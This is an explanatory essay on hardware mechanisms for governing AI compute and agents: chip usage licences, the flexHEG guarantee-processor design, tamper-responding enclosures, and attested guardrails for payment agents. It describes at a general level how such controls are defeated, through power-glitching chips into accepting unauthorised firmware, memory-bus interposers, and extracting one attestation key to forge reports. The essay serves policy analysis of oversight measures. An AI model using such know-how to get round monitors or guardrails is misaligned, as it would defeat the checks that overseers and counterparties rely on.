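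Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. The same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law, but Congress had not released the final defence bill by 4 December, so the Act could still change or be dropped.

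### Chips that need permission to run

A location check can reveal that a chip is in the wrong country but can't stop anyone there from using it, whereas a usage licence could. The manufacturer would store a licensing authority's public key in every chip. The authority would sign a message allowing, for example, chip number 4817 to run for 90 days or perform a certain amount of computing. The chip would check the signature, start counting down, and stop or slow down when the licence ran out. The owner could deliver the message on a memory stick, so the chip would never have to go online.

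A smuggled chip would become useless within 90 days even if nobody found it. An authority could also make licence renewal depend on the owner's past conduct. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving auditors evidence from enclaves about what the chips have been doing, and renewing the licence only if the auditors are satisfied. As with the bank's refusal of unsigned payments, the owner can reject the rules but then loses something valuable, here the use of the chips.

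Licences need different protection from location checks. Each chip holds only the authority's public key, and an owner who reads it gains nothing. The matching private key could unlock every chip, but the authority can keep it in a guarded building in its own country. The weak point is the chip's enforcement of the licence. An owner who could reset the countdown might use one licence forever, just as a host that restores an old copy of memory can reset the payment agent's daily total. An owner who could replace the firmware might remove the check. Petrie and Aarne explain that disturbing a chip's power supply at the right moment can make a poorly protected chip accept unauthorised firmware. Known defences include repeating the important checks.

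Existing chips might be able to run a licensing scheme after a firmware update, which the manufacturer would have to write and sign. The political obstacles are probably greater. A government could use non-renewal of a licence as a slow kill switch, and foreign buyers would know that a diplomatic quarrel could shut down their data centres. The Chip Security Act's restriction would probably make it hard for the Commerce Department to require such licences.

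### FlexHEG: a second processor in a sealed box

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious system called flexHEG. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor, that checks and can limit what the AI chip does. The system is mainly for agreements between states that don't trust each other or any outside inspector with the details of their AI programmes.

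Suppose two states agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The guarantee processors in a data centre record how much computation their chips contribute to a training run and exchange signed records with one another. They then produce a certificate showing that the total stayed below the limit. The other state can check the certificate without learning the exact total or anything about the model.

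The guarantee processor could also enforce the limit by blocking the AI chip. The owner alone could set the rules, or changing them might require approval from several states. To keep devices up to date, the guarantee processor could stop the chip unless the owner installed new firmware about every three months, which would have much the same effect as an expiring licence.

The guarantee processor needs reliable information about what the AI chip is doing. It could use the chip's own performance counters, but a dishonest owner might falsify those. Petrie and Aarne favour an "interlock" design, in which all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through a part that the guarantee processor can monitor or control. They suggest building this part into the network card, which connects the chip to the rest of the data centre and is easier to replace than the chip. The guarantee processor could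 then detect which chips are working together, even with little information about their internal design. This matters because each chip in a large training run may appear, on its own, to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication.

They describe several ways to turn these observations into a verdict. Developers could declare the calculations they plan to run and let the guarantee processor compare the declaration with what the chip runs. Or the device could take snapshots of the chip's memory at random moments and store their hashes. An auditor would later ask for the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how one led to the next. This method catches a false account without anyone having to watch every calculation, but it reveals the model to the auditor.

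If the memory is sealed inside the enclosure, an attacker would have to open the enclosure to attach an interposer to the memory bus, a device that can cost as little as $159 in parts. The enclosure also reduces the need for encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic between an H100 and its memory would take computing power equal to about 11% of the chip's own, compared with about 3% for the chip's links to other GPUs and about 0.5% for its main connection to the rest of the server.

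### What happens when somebody opens the enclosure

A tamper-evident enclosure shows inspectors afterwards that somebody has opened it. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for checking claims about past use if inspectors can visit. The enclosure needs no self-destruct mechanism and probably no battery, and its design could draw on the seals and cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material.

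A tamper-responding enclosure acts while an attack is happening. A fine wire mesh runs through its walls, and a circuit constantly measures the mesh's electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills through the wall. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, or unusual temperatures and voltages, and a battery keeps the monitoring running if someone cuts the power.

When the sensors detect an attack, the enclosure wipes its secrets, including the private key that signs claims. The attacker may still have a working AI chip, but it can no longer produce certificates or decrypt data meant for it, and other flexHEG devices would not work with it. Wiping the secrets protects them and stops forgeries, but it doesn't stop a state from openly using the chip for forbidden training. To prevent that, the enclosure could also destroy the chip, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses.

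Petrie and colleagues would keep this response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. That partly answers Reber's objection about kill switches, but a rule that blocks chips that haven't received a firmware update would still give somebody power over them.

Some designs use no battery and instead derive the secret key from small physical irregularities in the enclosure, so damaging the wall destroys the key. But producing the key might take seconds, which could be too slow to stop some attacks, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds.

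### How well such enclosures have worked

Banks and payment companies have used tamper-responding hardware for decades. A card terminal that costs a few hundred dollars typically contains a protective mesh and wipes its keys if somebody opens it. The security modules where banks keep their most important keys cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

The American FIPS 140 standard grades such modules, and Petrie and Aarne found four devices with its highest rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them. But the manufacturers reveal little about their defences, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the modules are very strong or few people have seriously attacked them.

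Researchers have got around the physical protection on older products. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys from IBM's 4758 module with about $1,000 of equipment. They exploited a flaw in the software that banks used with it, without opening the enclosure. In 2008 another Cambridge team showed that very cheap improvised tools could capture card data from two widely used card terminals, both of which had passed official security evaluations. The terminals' tamper protection did not cover all the places where the data travelled.

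There is less public evidence about military hardware. In 2012, researchers reported an undocumented way to access the protected contents of a programmable chip sold for military use, though its manufacturer denied designing a backdoor. Petrie and Aarne mention rumours of more advanced US government projects. They conclude that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but that states can probably defeat them.

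AI chips are also much harder to enclose than a bank's keys because they produce so much heat. Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts, and an enclosure has to release that heat while keeping tools out. Designers could put a very thin protective layer between the chip and its cooler, or seal a loop of liquid inside the enclosure and pass the heat through the wall. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path to the chip.

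Prototypes exist for parts of the system. One flexHEG prototype identifies what a chip is doing from detailed measurements of its power use. Another research prototype uses radio waves to detect intrusions into an enclosure, but its developers had tested it only with metal probes. Neither is a complete sealed unit ready for a data centre.

An enclosure around a whole rack of servers would be quicker to develop than one fitted to each chip, but an attacker who got through it would reach dozens of chips at once. Technicians also can't repair a failed chip without opening the enclosure. Manufacturers could include spare chips, as they include spare memory in solid-state drives.

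Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that extra costs become a significant burden at 1% to 2% of a chip's price in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations require the hardware, and 20% if it has high-level support. For a $30,000 chip, that is $300 to $600, $1,500 and $6,000. The cost of a card terminal suggests that a simple mesh could fit within the lowest figure, but the top-rated bank modules cost far more.

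Time is a bigger problem. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. They also estimated that new chips with flexHEG built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in leading AI development. Even if a manufacturer had started when their study came out in April 2025, the replacement would have finished around the end of 2028 at the earliest. Adding devices to existing chips would be faster, but an attacker might find them easier to disconnect.

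### Five differences from an enclave guardrail

Compute governance and agent guardrails both depend on a distant machine making honest reports, but they ask for different things.

| | Location check | FlexHEG limit on training | Guardrail in an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be proved | The chip is within a certain distance of a trusted server | Total computing stayed below a limit | This particular action passed the approved rules |
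| How often | Every few days or weeks | Throughout training, with a certificate at the end | Before every important action |
| Who owns the hardware | A foreign buyer or cloud company | A developer or state bound by the agreement | The agent's developer or a cloud company |
| How much cheating is tolerable | A few missing chips among thousands | A small share of the total computing | Very little for a large payment, more for a small one |
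| What one extracted key gives away | The location of one chip | False claims about one device, and data that others send to it | False reports for any number of agents, until somebody revokes the key |

Compute governance has a large advantage in the last row. A register of exported chips lists each chip once, so a smuggler hiding 1,000 chips has to extract 1,000 keys. Each key may be hard to extract, because opening the package of a GPU like the H100 would probably destroy the chip. A developer faking guardrails needs only one attestation key, which can sign attestations for every agent the developer runs.

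Breaking into one device does more damage under FlexHEG than under a location check. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each device encrypts its outgoing data with one key and shares that key with every device that needs to read the data. Someone who broke into one device could therefore read data from the devices that send to it, and might also imitate them. The risk of imitation would be lower if each device occasionally signed with its private key.

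### Do facts about thousands of chips need less perfect hardware?

Inspectors can discover large-scale cheating by checking a small sample of chips. Suppose a state has 10,000 sealed chips and has tampered with 1,000 of them. If inspectors examine 50 at random, the chance that they miss every altered chip is about 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. If the seals reveal tampering only half the time, the inspectors would still catch the state about 92% of the time. If the state had altered only one chip, 50 inspections with perfect seals would find it just 0.5% of the time. However, a single H100 would need centuries to reach the training limit.

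A payment guardrail can't rely on averages in this way. If the bank could recognise only half of forged reports, half of the fraudulent payments would go through. The bank could accept that for a $5 purchase, as card companies accept some fraud, but not for a $5 million transfer. The claim that compute governance can manage with less perfect hardware is therefore mostly right, although guardrails for small, reversible actions can also tolerate some failures.

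The calculation assumes that altering one chip doesn't make it easy to alter the rest, and that altered chips look different. Attacks on enclaves have often violated both assumptions. Fabricked and Mior, for example, could work on any vulnerable server of the same type and produced false reports with genuine signatures. If a similar flaw in flexHEG let a state falsify its FLOP counts through software, the state could do so on all 10,000 chips, and inspectors looking for broken seals would find nothing wrong. Small, open designs reduce this risk. Petrie and Aarne also suggest fitting several guarantee processors from different manufacturers and having them compare results.

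Counting also doesn't help with some dangers. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a criminal group with a stolen model might need only a single server. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that flexHEG could govern only the most advanced AI development.

### Is a state the harder adversary?

Compute governance appears to need much better hardware than guardrails do, because the chips must protect a secret for years while held by the people with the most reason to extract it. A company that wants to cheat a bank may have one good engineer and a server or two. A state can own thousands of sealed chips, destroy some for practice and assign a large laboratory to attack the rest. In RAND's attacker classes, the company might be OC2 and the state OC5.

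How much it matters that a state could learn to open the enclosures depends on the cost of opening each additional chip. Suppose a state spends $100 million learning to open an enclosure without triggering its tamper response. If each chip then costs $1,000 to open, the state can free 10,000 chips for $110 million, much less than the $300 million it would have paid for them at $30,000 each. If each chip costs $50,000 to open, the total is $600 million, and buying unprotected chips on the black market would be cheaper. This cost per chip is probably the most important missing number in the debate over flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne say that it is difficult to estimate, and nobody has published a reliable figure.

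An enclosure that a state can defeat might still give other states time to respond, if opening the chips takes long enough. A laboratory that could safely open five chips a week would need about three years to collect 800 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP after another year of training. At 100 chips a week, it would need two months to collect them.

Assurance also depends on whether a state plans to cheat secretly or openly. A state that cheats secretly has to avoid detection by seals, cameras, inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, as well as by the enclosure's sensors. Petrie and Aarne recommend combining hardware with these other sources of evidence. A state that has decided to break the agreement openly can expel the inspectors and take as long as it needs to tamper with the chips. Tamper evidence is then useless, and only chips that destroy themselves or stop working unless they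 receive new permission would slow the state down. A bank doesn't have this problem with a payment agent, because a developer who openly abandons the guardrail loses access to the account.

A treaty between major powers has to hold against a state, which is a harder adversary than a smuggler, so no available hardware should be its only safeguard. Export controls usually face a smuggler who wants to resell chips quickly. The smuggler's customer may be a state with a good laboratory, but that laboratory would have to extract a key from every chip it wanted to hide. A fairly simple location check could therefore raise the cost of smuggling considerably, even if a state could defeat it on any one chip.

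Petrie and Aarne think that software running in existing enclaves could provide useful records of how developers use chips within one country, where a major effort to defeat the system would be hard to hide. They don't expect it to withstand a sophisticated opponent with unrestricted physical access. It also can't stop a developer from running other software on the same chips, just as an attested guardrail can't stop a developer from running a second agent without one.

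### Guardrails inside sealed hardware

One proposed use of flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment, combines the hardest parts of both problems. A developer would encrypt a model so that it could run only on approved flexHEG devices with certain safeguards switched on. One state could give a rival permanent, private use of its best model without handing over the weights.

Having many devices does not make this use more secure. If the rival extracts the decryption key from just one of 10,000 devices, it can copy the weights and run them anywhere without the safeguards, and destroying the other devices would not undo that. The hardware would have to be as reliable as a guardrail for million-dollar payments and also resist attacks by a state for as long as the model was worth stealing.

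A simple guardrail is much easier to seal. The payment agent's spending limit needs so little computing that it would produce almost no heat and would fit in the kind of security module banks already use. The agent and its language model would stay on ordinary servers. The developer could own the module and keep it in its own office, because opening it would wipe the key. The software inside would still need careful review, as Bond and Clayton's attack shows, but the bank would no longer depend on the exposed memory of a general-purpose server.
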